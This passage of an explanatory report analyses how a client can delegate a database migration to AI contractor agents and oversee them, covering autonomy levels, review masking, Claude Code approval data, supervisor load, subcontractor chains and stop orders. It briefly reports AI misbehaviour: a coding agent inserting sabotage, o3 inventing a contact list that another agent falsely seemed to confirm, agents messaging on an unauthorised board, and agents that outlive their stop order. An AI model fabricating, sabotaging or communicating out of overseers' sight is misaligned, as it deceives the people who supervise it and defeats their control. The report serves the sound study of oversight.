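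Finally, the contractor in the model knows the true cost exactly, whereas real contractors have to estimate it, and language models tend to overrate their own work. If the contractor's estimates are typically off by more than about 27 dollars, the client would do at least as well by approving 50 dollars every time.

### Formal and real authority

A contract may reserve a decision for the client without giving the client much influence over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which depends on who has the information. If the client has the right to choose a format for customer numbers but has never looked at the numbers, it will probably accept whatever the contractor recommends. The paper lists several things that increase a subordinate's real authority, including an overloaded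 superior and an urgent decision.

"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) argues that giving an agent more real authority, meaning effective control over decisions, encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control. Suppose a contractor can spend 6 dollars of computing on finding the best conversion method, and earns a 10-dollar bonus if the client adopts it. If the client overrules 30 percent of the contractor's recommendations, the expected bonus is 7 dollars, which is more than the computing costs, so the contractor investigates. If the client overrules half of them, the expected bonus falls to 5 dollars and the contractor does better to guess, even if the client has a good reason each time.

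In laboratory experiments, control did harm partly because people resented it. Overruling a contractor can discourage it from investigating even without resentment, because it no longer gains from what it finds out. A language model may investigate just as thoroughly after ten rejections, but the company that runs it decides how much computing to use and has little reason to pay for advice that clients ignore. A client that wants the contractor to investigate could name some decisions on which it won't overrule the contractor and make the rest itself.

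### Setting discretion by role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by what the user does. The user can be a person or another AI agent, so it corresponds to the client in this report.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | In the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request. | The client plans each step and asks the contractor for commands. |
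| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over any part. | The client copies the payments table while the contractor copies the rest. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice. | The contractor asks which format the client prefers for customer numbers. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but stops before consequential actions. | The contractor asks before deleting the old table. |
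| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch and intervene. | The client reads progress reports and can stop the job. |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult the user before every action, or let a weak one work alone on a simple, well-defined task. They also propose autonomy certificates, which an outside body would issue to tell other developers and agents how an agent behaves.

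The levels describe the options but don't determine which one suits a particular job. Most jobs also need more than one level. In the migration, the client could be an observer while the contractor copies records, a consultant when it meets an unfamiliar format, and an approver when it needs to delete something.

### Setting discretion by reversibility

The client can also set discretion separately for each kind of action, according to how much harm it could do and how easily someone could undo it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) combines the five user roles with five levels of power. An agent at the lowest level can only reason about the text it receives. At successively higher levels, it can also use safe local tools, read outside sources, make changes that are easy to undo, and finally make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments.

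Safin and Balta argue that an agent with more independence should have narrower powers, because a person has fewer chances to correct it. An agent that scans new legislation day and night can work alone if it can only read and post summaries to an internal page. An agent that updates official records can have broader powers if an official starts each step. They illustrate the relationship with a sketch and two public-sector examples, but don't measure it.

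Changing how the work is done can make more of it reversible. If the contractor writes to a trial copy of the new database and only the client can make that copy live, the client can safely give the contractor wide discretion over it.

Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, which always stop the work at a fixed step, from escalation, where the agent decides when to stop. They recommend checkpoints where the need for review is clear in advance, and escalation where the agent is reliable on some inputs but not others. Escalation relies on the agent to judge its own limits, which agents did poorly in the tests of overconfidence. A client should therefore use a checkpoint for the deletion.

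### Setting discretion by track record

A client can also give the contractor more freedom as its record improves, but this can take a lot of evidence. A contractor that fails one job in seven still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 20 in a row successfully. To rule out a 1 in 2,200 chance of disaster per job with the same confidence, the client would need to see about 6,600 jobs in a row without one.

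A track record can therefore justify more discretion over frequent decisions where mistakes do little harm, but seldom over rare decisions where a mistake would be disastrous. The record also has to cover the same kind of decision, since a contractor that copies addresses well may be bad at recognising duplicates. If the contractor's developer replaces the underlying model, much of the old record may no longer apply.

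The record can mislead in another way if someone has been correcting the work. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. Suppose the contractor gets 600 of 900 addresses right and a reviewer fixes 210 of the 300 wrong ones. The client then receives 810 correct addresses, or 90 percent. If the client takes 90 percent as the contractor's own success rate and removes the reviewer, the rate falls to 67 percent.

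In general, if σ is the contractor's own success rate and c is the share of errors that the reviewer fixes, the success rate of the delivered work is

σ + (1 − σ)c.

Azevedo's masking index is this rate divided by σ. The table shows it for a reviewer who fixes 70 percent of errors.

| Contractor's own success rate | Success rate after review | Masking index |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 1.70 |
| 67% | 90% | 1.35 |
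| 80% | 94% | 1.18 |
| 95% | 98.5% | 1.04 |

Masking is worst for the contractors that least deserve more discretion. It also hides decline, so if a contractor's own rate drops from 67 to 50 percent, the client sees a drop of only five points.

The client should record the work both before and after correction, and use the first record to decide how much discretion the contractor keeps. In the migration, the 6,000 damaged postcodes should count against the contractor even though the final database is correct. The client should also note the cause of each error, because some come from its own unclear instructions.

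### The Minimum Sufficient Oversight principle

Azevedo builds masking into a larger proposal, the Minimum Sufficient Oversight principle, which is meant to calculate how much to delegate. For each type of task, let α be the share of the work that the contractor handles under supervision, and σ its own success rate. For tasks that either succeed or fail, the principle chooses the values of α that minimise the sum of

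α² / √(σ(1 − σ))

over all types of task, while the average of ασ stays at or above a target. The square makes it expensive to concentrate delegation on one type of task. The square root comes from the Fisher metric, a statistical measure of how easily data can distinguish one success rate from another. The solution is

α = kσ√(σ(1 − σ)),

up to a maximum that depends on the contractor's record. The constant k is large enough to meet the target.

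This quantity peaks when the contractor is right 75 percent of the time, and falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100 percent. If the contractor gets 75 percent of addresses right and 99.9 percent of names, the share of names delegated under the formula is only about a tenth of the share of addresses. Azevedo explains that review seldom finds errors in very reliable work. That supports reviewing the names less, but it is a poor reason to delegate fewer of them. The paper describes α variously as delegated work, authority and the burden of oversight, which should not all rise and fall together. The basic formula also has no term for the harm an error would do, so a misspelt street counts the same as a deleted table.

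A simpler formula in the paper is more useful. If the client needs a success rate of p, the reviewer has to check at least this share of the work:

(p − σ) / ((1 − σ)c).

Suppose a contractor is right 55 percent of the time and a reviewer fixes 65 percent of the errors in the work she checks. To reach a success rate of 80 percent, she must check about 85 percent of the work. Checking everything would raise the rate only to 84 percent, so a client that needs 90 percent should find a better contractor or reviewer, or divide the task into easier parts.

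Azevedo also estimates how long a contractor can work before someone has to intervene, by dividing its margin above the target by the rate at which quality declines. In a reconstructed software project, the best achievable success rate is 86 percent and the target is 75 percent. The complexity of the work subtracts another 4.6 points, which leaves a margin of 6.4 points. If quality falls by 1.2 points per period, the margin lasts about 5.3 periods.

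The evidence for these results comes from that reconstructed project and from simulations that use the same equations as the theory. In the simulations, a client that relied on corrected results granted 36 percent too much authority, and the estimate of working time was about 20 percent too long. The simulations assume that the reviewer's success rate is fixed and that the contractor doesn't adapt to review. Both assumptions are doubtful, because a human reviewer may skim a good contractor's work and a contractor may rely on the reviewer to find its errors. Azevedo acknowledges these limits and the lack of comparisons with established methods. The warning about masking needs much weaker assumptions, because it follows from the arithmetic of correction.

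### How people grant discretion to coding agents

Some of the best data on discretion in practice concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its use between late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. They could also interrupt the agent at any time.

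| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt. But experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more input. We can't tell from the data whether they interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed.

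Of the users' interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and only 5 percent changed the requirements. Claude stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35 percent of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

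Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, where approving each step is less practical. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions, and a client's largest losses may come from a few of them. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it sometimes labeled actions as involving people when they did not.

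A later study, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), suggests that approval often gives users little real authority. Users approved 97 percent of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed. Many of the actions were probably harmless, but 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands.

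To test how carefully people review requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check would have blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

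Anthropic has since made this check, called auto mode, the default for most individual and team plans. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, so the agent loses discretion when it keeps attempting risky actions.

These are the vendor's own figures, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he points out that the check missed 11 percent of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes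 changes to live systems.

Some approvals are worth requiring despite the low detection rate. In the earlier example, asking before the deletion costs 5 dollars in delay. It prevents an average of 27 dollars in losses if the reviewer catches 13.6 percent of mistakes, and 10 dollars if the reviewer catches 5 percent. A client that requires approval only before deletions will also see few requests, so it is less likely to become careless in reviewing them.

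Users seem to keep more control over goals than over methods. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributes about 70 percent of planning decisions to users, but only 20 percent of execution decisions. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, compared with 12 for an expert. Novices' sessions also reached verified success less often, 15 percent of the time compared with 28 to 33 percent for users with at least intermediate expertise. The study can't show that the extra discretion caused the extra success. Clients who understand the job may give clearer instructions, which make it safer and more productive to leave the method to the contractor.

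### Limits in advance and adjustment during use

The testers' declining attention supports setting limits before the work starts. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that monitoring weakens as automation grows, because a person who watches a largely automatic process loses concentration and gets used to anomalies. Checking every action would also defeat the purpose of delegating. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails and appointments an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each one would save her little work, but if she reviews only overall patterns, she may learn too late that the agent has disclosed unpublished results.

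Baum and colleagues propose that the client write down rules, constraints, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts. Afterwards, the client inspects the agent's records and revises these instructions for the next job. The client can still intervene during the work, but the instructions specify when. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no test of whether clients can write adequate instructions.

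Clients may not be able to set the right limits in advance. They often delegate because they don't know what the contractor will find, so some of their limits will be too tight and others will miss the real danger. For example, a ban on all changes to customer numbers will stop the contractor from fixing those in the second format, while a ban only on deletion will still let it overwrite good addresses with bad ones.

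Anthropic's usage studies support adjusting how much discretion an agent has. Based on the February data, the company opposes laws requiring a person to approve every action, because they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. As a vendor, Anthropic benefits from fewer restrictions on agents, although the later test with paid testers supports its doubts about constant approval. But that test also weakens the case for relying on people to notice problems as they arise.

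The client can choose between the two methods for each decision, depending on how much damage a mistake could do before anyone noticed. The terms for the migration might look like this.

| Decision | At the start | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying a dropped connection | The contractor decides. | After three failures in a row, it reports to the client. |
| Converting an unfamiliar format | The contractor proposes a rule and the client approves it. | Once the client has accepted several rules unchanged, the contractor applies new ones to a trial copy and reports them. |
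| Merging duplicate customers | The contractor only marks them. | If the client agrees with 200 marked pairs in a row, the contractor merges the rest and keeps the originals. |
| Deleting the old table | The client checks the copy and approves. | Nothing |
| Sending customer data outside the company | Forbidden | Nothing |

The 200 pairs should be a random sample, and the client should judge them before anyone corrects them. A contractor that misjudges 1.5 percent of pairs would have about a 5 percent chance of passing this test. The test is good enough for mergers the client can reverse. The last two limits stay fixed because a single migration can't produce a record long enough to rule out a disaster.

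## What happens when there are many contractors, or contractors with their own contractors?

Judging 200 pairs of customers takes time, and so far the client has had only one contractor to check. If the retailer moves several databases at once, the client may hire a contractor for each, but it will have no more time for checking. A contractor may also hire a contractor of its own, and then an agent that the client has never dealt with does some of the work.

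### Span of control

A manager's span of control is the number of workers the manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term from research on human organisations, where the right number depends on the kind of work and on how much reliability matters compared with cost.

A check every two hours was cheapest for the contractor that updates customers' details. If each check takes a person 15 minutes, she can check eight such contractors every two hours, with no time for anything else. If there are more than eight, she has to check each one less often.

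| Contractors | Hours between checks | Cost per contractor per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | $4.00 | $32 |
| 16 | 4 | $5.00 | $80 |
| 32 | 8 | $8.50 | $272 |

Doubling her load does modest harm, but doubling it again is expensive. With 32 contractors, hiring three more checkers would cut the total cost to 128 dollars an hour, including the cost of the extra checks.

She could instead wait for exceptions and look at a contractor only when it asks a question or sets off an alarm. Suppose each contractor needs her about once an hour, at random, and each case takes her ten minutes. With three contractors, a case waits five minutes on average; with four, ten minutes; and with five, 25 minutes. Six contractors would fill her hour, and the queue would keep growing. Managing by exception saves time when exceptions are rare, but it has a sharper limit than scheduled checks.

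*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. An organisation can also measure how long reviewers spend on each case to check whether they are still paying attention.

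### How many agents people supervise

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 programmers at a research organisation who had experience running several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three sessions at a time, and most ran between two and four. The most anyone had run in their ordinary setup was eight, although one also described giving small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. They most consistently missed signals that an agent had hit an error or needed clarification, so an agent could sit idle until its user happened to look.

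The researchers then built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and highlights the ones that need attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects for 20 minutes, one with the dashboard and one without.

| Average per developer | Without the dashboard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would feel comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
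| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |

The dashboard didn't significantly increase the developers' sense of control or their reported success in redirecting agents. The experiment also didn't require them to review the code, so it measures how many agents people can keep busy, which may be more than they can check properly. All the participants came from one company, and most were fairly new to working this way, so experienced supervisors might manage more.

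Warnings don't help if people ignore them. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

A model, instead of a person, could coordinate the agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect a central coordinator to have a span of control too, because its computing power is limited and decisions would queue up waiting for it, but they give no number. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that agents that monitor other agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor.

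Several contractors can also make changes that conflict. Suppose one converts the old customer numbers in the customer table while another keeps them in the orders table. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but thousands of orders no longer match a customer. Of the 16 developers in the dashboard experiment, 14 had previously seen agents make overlapping or conflicting changes. One programmer in the interviews found that reconciling such changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another. The client can avoid much of this by deciding shared questions, such as the number format, before work starts and telling every contractor the decision.

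### A chain of contractors

Suppose the client, A, hires contractor B for the customer migration, and B hires C to extract the 12,000 archived customers. A can read the records that arrive in the new database but may not be able to find out how C produced them.

Tomašev and colleagues give several reasons why a client, A, may be unable to monitor a subcontractor, C, directly. A's contract is with the contractor, B, so A has no right to C's logs or reports unless the contracts provide for it. B may want to keep C's identity secret, perhaps because A could hire C directly next time. The agents may also use different monitoring protocols or have agreed on different levels of privacy. Tomašev and colleagues propose attestation, in which B signs a statement about the work that A can't observe.

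1. B checks C's work, as any client would.
2. B writes a summary, such as "12,000 records extracted, 300 compared with the originals, no differences found."
3. B signs the summary with a private cryptographic key and includes it in its next report to A.
4. A uses B's public key to confirm that B signed the summary and that nobody has changed it since.
5. A judges whether B is able to check this kind of work.

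The signature stops B from later denying that it made the statement, but it doesn't make the statement true. A contractor that compares postcodes as numbers can honestly report and sign the results of a worthless check. Most of the value therefore depends on the last step, for which Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring.

A can also test B, for example by asking it to run its check on a file with 20 planted faults. If B finds 18, the best estimate is that it catches 90 percent of such faults, but with only 20 faults in the test, the true rate could plausibly be between 68 and 99 percent. The planted faults should resemble the ones C is likely to make.

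Responsibility follows the same path as the reports. If C loses records, A claims compensation from B, which can't excuse itself by blaming C, and B claims from C. This works only if B can pay. Tomašev and colleagues propose that long chains include points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. If B were doing a 200-dollar job, it could hardly cover a 10,000-dollar loss, so it would have to stop and ask before letting C delete anything.

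It may also be hard to tell who caused a loss. Reid and colleagues distinguish cases where the records are incomplete, cases where they are complete but the decisive step is hard to find, and cases where there was no decisive step because several reasonable actions combined to do harm. Better logs help with the first two. For the third, as with the orders that lost their customers, the parties have to agree in the contract, in advance, who pays.

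### How many faults reach the client

Each link in a chain is another place where a report can get lost. Suppose C has hired D, and D's work contains a fault. The client hears of it only if D tells C, C tells B and B tells A. If each of these three links passes on a fault nine times in ten, the client hears of

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or 73 percent of faults. Now add a spot check by the client that finds one fault in five. It finds a fifth of the 27 percent that the chain missed, which raises the total to 78 percent.

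| Change | Share of faults the client learns of |
|---|---|
| Three links, no spot check | 73% |
| Three links and the spot check | 78% |
| Two links, no spot check | 81% |
| Three links that each pass on 95 percent | 86% |

Removing a link helps slightly more than this spot check, and making every link more reliable helps more still. But the client may be unable to do either, while it can arrange the spot check itself if it has access to the results. The check also helps more as the chain gets longer. With ten links, the client would hear of only 35 percent of faults without the check and 48 percent with it.

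These figures assume that the links fail independently and that the spot check is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the chain reported it. If all three links tend to drop the same faults, the chain does better than the calculation suggests. In the extreme case, all three drop the same one fault in ten, and the other nine always reach the client. The spot check is more sensitive to the assumption. The total stays at 73 percent if the check finds only faults that the client hears of anyway, and rises to 93 percent if it finds only unreported ones. A client should therefore look for faults in a different way from its contractors. If they all count rows, for instance, the client could compare addresses with recent deliveries.

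### Monitoring the subcontract

The client might also ask to see B's contract with C. *Monitoring Subcontracting in a Supplier's Hierarchy* (Cella, 2011) analyses whether this is worthwhile even if it costs nothing. In its model, a client needs equal amounts of goods from two firms but contracts only with the first, which hires the second. The first firm can find out how expensive the second is to employ, and it profits from knowing this when the client doesn't. If the client can monitor the subcontract, the first firm loses that advantage, but it also loses its reason to find out.

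For example, suppose the extraction costs C either 40 or 80 dollars, with equal probability, and B can pay 5 dollars to find out which.

- **Without monitoring:** B always tells A that C costs 80 dollars. A needs the work and can't disprove this, so it pays 80. Half the time B pays C only 40 and keeps the rest.
- **With monitoring:** A pays only the price in the subcontract, which it hopes will average 60 dollars. But B now gains nothing by learning C's true cost. It saves its 5 dollars and offers C 80, which C accepts in either case. A sees a genuine contract for 80 dollars and pays it.
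- **With monitoring and a bonus:** A pays B an extra 10 dollars whenever the subcontract costs 40. B earns the bonus half the time, which just covers the cost of investigating. A now pays 65 dollars on average.

Monitoring ends up saving A 15 dollars instead of the expected 20. If investigating cost B 20 dollars or more, A would save nothing. Cella similarly finds that monitoring is cheaper than not monitoring in a range of cases, even after the principal has paid the contractor to investigate.

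The problem comes from B's freedom to choose the subcontract. In an earlier version of the paper, *Monitoring Subcontracting in a Suppliers' Hierarchy* (2005), Cella concludes that monitoring is much less effective when the contractor has this freedom than when the principal can impose her preferred subcontract. A client that wants to see subcontracts should therefore also set some of their terms. For the migration, these could include the checks B must make and A's right to inspect C's logs.

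A could also avoid the chain by hiring C directly. *The Organization of Supplier Networks* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2004) models two suppliers who may collude, and finds that the principal always earns less profit by letting one subcontract to the other than by contracting with both. Under different assumptions, *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1995) shows that delegation need not cost the principal anything extra if she can monitor each agent's contribution well enough and the parties sign their contracts in the right order. *Decentralization and Collusion* finds that hiring a single general contractor can be best when the amount the agents can be made to pay is limited.

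These are models of firms that know their own costs, so they are more useful for understanding the price of C's work than faults in it. They also don't account for the client's limited attention. If A hires C directly, A gains the right to inspect C but also has another contractor to supervise, which it may have hired B to avoid.

### Instructions on the way down

C usually receives instructions in B's words. Suppose A tells B to keep postcodes exactly as they appear in the old database, and B asks C to send the archive as a spreadsheet. C's spreadsheet program treats the postcodes as numbers and drops their leading zeros. C did what B asked, and the request seemed harmless, but C never learned that the postcodes had to stay unchanged.

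Tomašev and colleagues worry that each agent in a long chain may pass along a misunderstanding without thinking. People who accept an authority have a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they carry out without question, and a language model may likewise carry out any request that its safety training doesn't forbid. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question a request that is permitted but ambiguous in its context.

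Asking a question costs more in a chain, though. When a question cost 3 dollars, the contractor had to be 94 percent sure before acting without asking. If C has to ask A through B, and this doubles the cost to 6 dollars, C only has to be 88 percent sure. C will therefore guess more often than B would, even though C knows less about what A wants.

Corrections also arrive late. If B, C and D each read their messages every four hours, a correction waits an average of two hours at each, or six hours in total, before D acts on it. In that time, D will have copied 6,000 more records the wrong way.

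The simplest remedy is to send the client's original wording down the chain along with each contractor's own instructions. C would then have seen the sentence about postcodes. Reid and colleagues recommend a standard form for each handover, stating the objective, the task, the context, and who is handing the work to whom, so that a person can follow it from one agent to the next.

But passing on everything can give C information it has no right to see. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarised meetings between several parties and leaked private information about 40 percent of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it. B should therefore pass on every requirement that affects C's work, but only the customer data that C needs.

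The same applies to permissions. B should let C read the archive and do nothing else, even if B itself can write to both databases. C could still get round this limit by asking B to delete something. If B agrees, security specialists call it a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of an agent that lacks that authority. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this, since they tend to treat any request they receive as legitimate. They propose checking, before each sensitive action, whether someone with the authority to approve it has done so.

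### Stop orders

A stop order can get lost in the same way as a report. If each of three links forwards it nine times in ten, the last contractor keeps working in 27 percent of cases. This may be worse than losing a report, because the contractor goes on spending money and changing data.

The client might also stop B successfully, but B shuts down before telling C. C then becomes what Reid and colleagues call an orphaned instance, which keeps running with nobody in charge of it. They recommend that an agent always shut down the agents it has launched before stopping itself, that each agent have a time limit, and that the platform cap how many agents can run at once.

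A time limit works even if every message fails. Suppose C can write to the new database only with a permission that A renews every hour. If A stops renewing it, C has to stop within the hour and wastes at most 4 dollars of copying. A has to renew the permission directly. If A renewed B's permission, B renewed C's and C renewed D's, each for an hour at a time, D could continue for nearly three hours after A's last renewal. A broken connection to A also halts work that nobody wanted to stop, so the contractors need safe stopping points.

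### Studies of failure in groups of agents

The best-known early study of how groups of agents fail is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts examined 150 records of agents working together on programming and mathematics, and the researchers sorted the failures into 14 categories. A language model then used these categories to label 1,642 records from seven systems. The systems failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks.

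In one example, an agent that handled a phone service knew that usernames had to be in a certain format but didn't tell the agent supervising it. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. Such cases were rare. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) lists the shares for all 14 kinds of failure.

| Kind of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Withholding information | 0.85% |
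| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Losing the history of the conversation | 2.8% |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

The first three rows, which all involve lost information, add up to less than 6 percent, while weak checking accounts for over 17 percent. The 14 shares add up to 100 percent, so each is a share of all failures, not how often that failure occurs in a run. The study used models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. Its failure rates are out of date, though other researchers still use its categories.

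Later results support its concern about checking. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful investigations by agents built on three newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking occurred in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. No other kind of failure separated the two groups as clearly.

Withholding may be more common than the early figure of 0.85 percent suggests. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) found it in 18.5 percent of conversations between small open models, but the two figures aren't comparable because the second is a share of conversations. Training the models to share information reduced failures of checking or stopping from 58.8 to 53.5 percent of conversations, but barely changed how often they withheld it.

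Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups of equals that debated a question before answering it. In 94.9 percent of 3,211 failed debates, the agents failed to recover from or correct an error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35 percent. The biggest difference was that agents held on to a wrong view of the problem in 60 percent of failed debates but only 8 percent of successful ones.

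Increasing a group of debating agents from three to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, partly because larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. A client that is unsure about C's work would probably gain more by giving B access to the original archive than by hiring more agents to discuss the work. But the debating agents were equals with no client, so the result may not fully apply to contractors.

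Extra checkers can also reject good work. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a failure in a group of agents searching for mathematical proofs and traces it to two cautious rules. The system required every checker to agree and counted a checker's technical error as a refusal. If five checkers each had a technical error one time in ten, independently of one another, these rules would reject 41 percent of sound proofs.

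All these counts depend on how the researchers classify failures. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without an error message, and that language models often disagree about how to classify the same failures. Differences of a few percentage points between categories therefore mean little.

### Contractors that communicate with one another

Contractors on the same job often have good reason to exchange information. For example, a contractor copying orders needs to know what another has done with the customer numbers, and asking directly is quicker than going through the client. But the client can't correct a misunderstanding in messages it doesn't see.

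Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a project in which agents work together in public. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. o3 asked Claude Sonnet to find it. Sonnet found nothing, but created an empty file with the list's name in the shared folder. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

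A label on the file showing who created it and from what source would have made the mistake easier to spot. Reid and colleagues also suggest using models from different companies, but the Village was already doing so, and the false belief still spread.

Contractors may also communicate through channels that the client never provided. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. A client that reads only its own messages with each contractor would miss this, so it also needs records of the files and network connections the contractors use.

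Agreement between contractors is also weaker evidence if they have communicated. If two contractors separately count 52,000 customers, each count supports the other. But if the second has read the first one's report, it may have repeated the figure instead of counting independently. The client can ask both for their figures before they talk, and keep those answers in case one contractor later abandons a correct figure to agree with the other.
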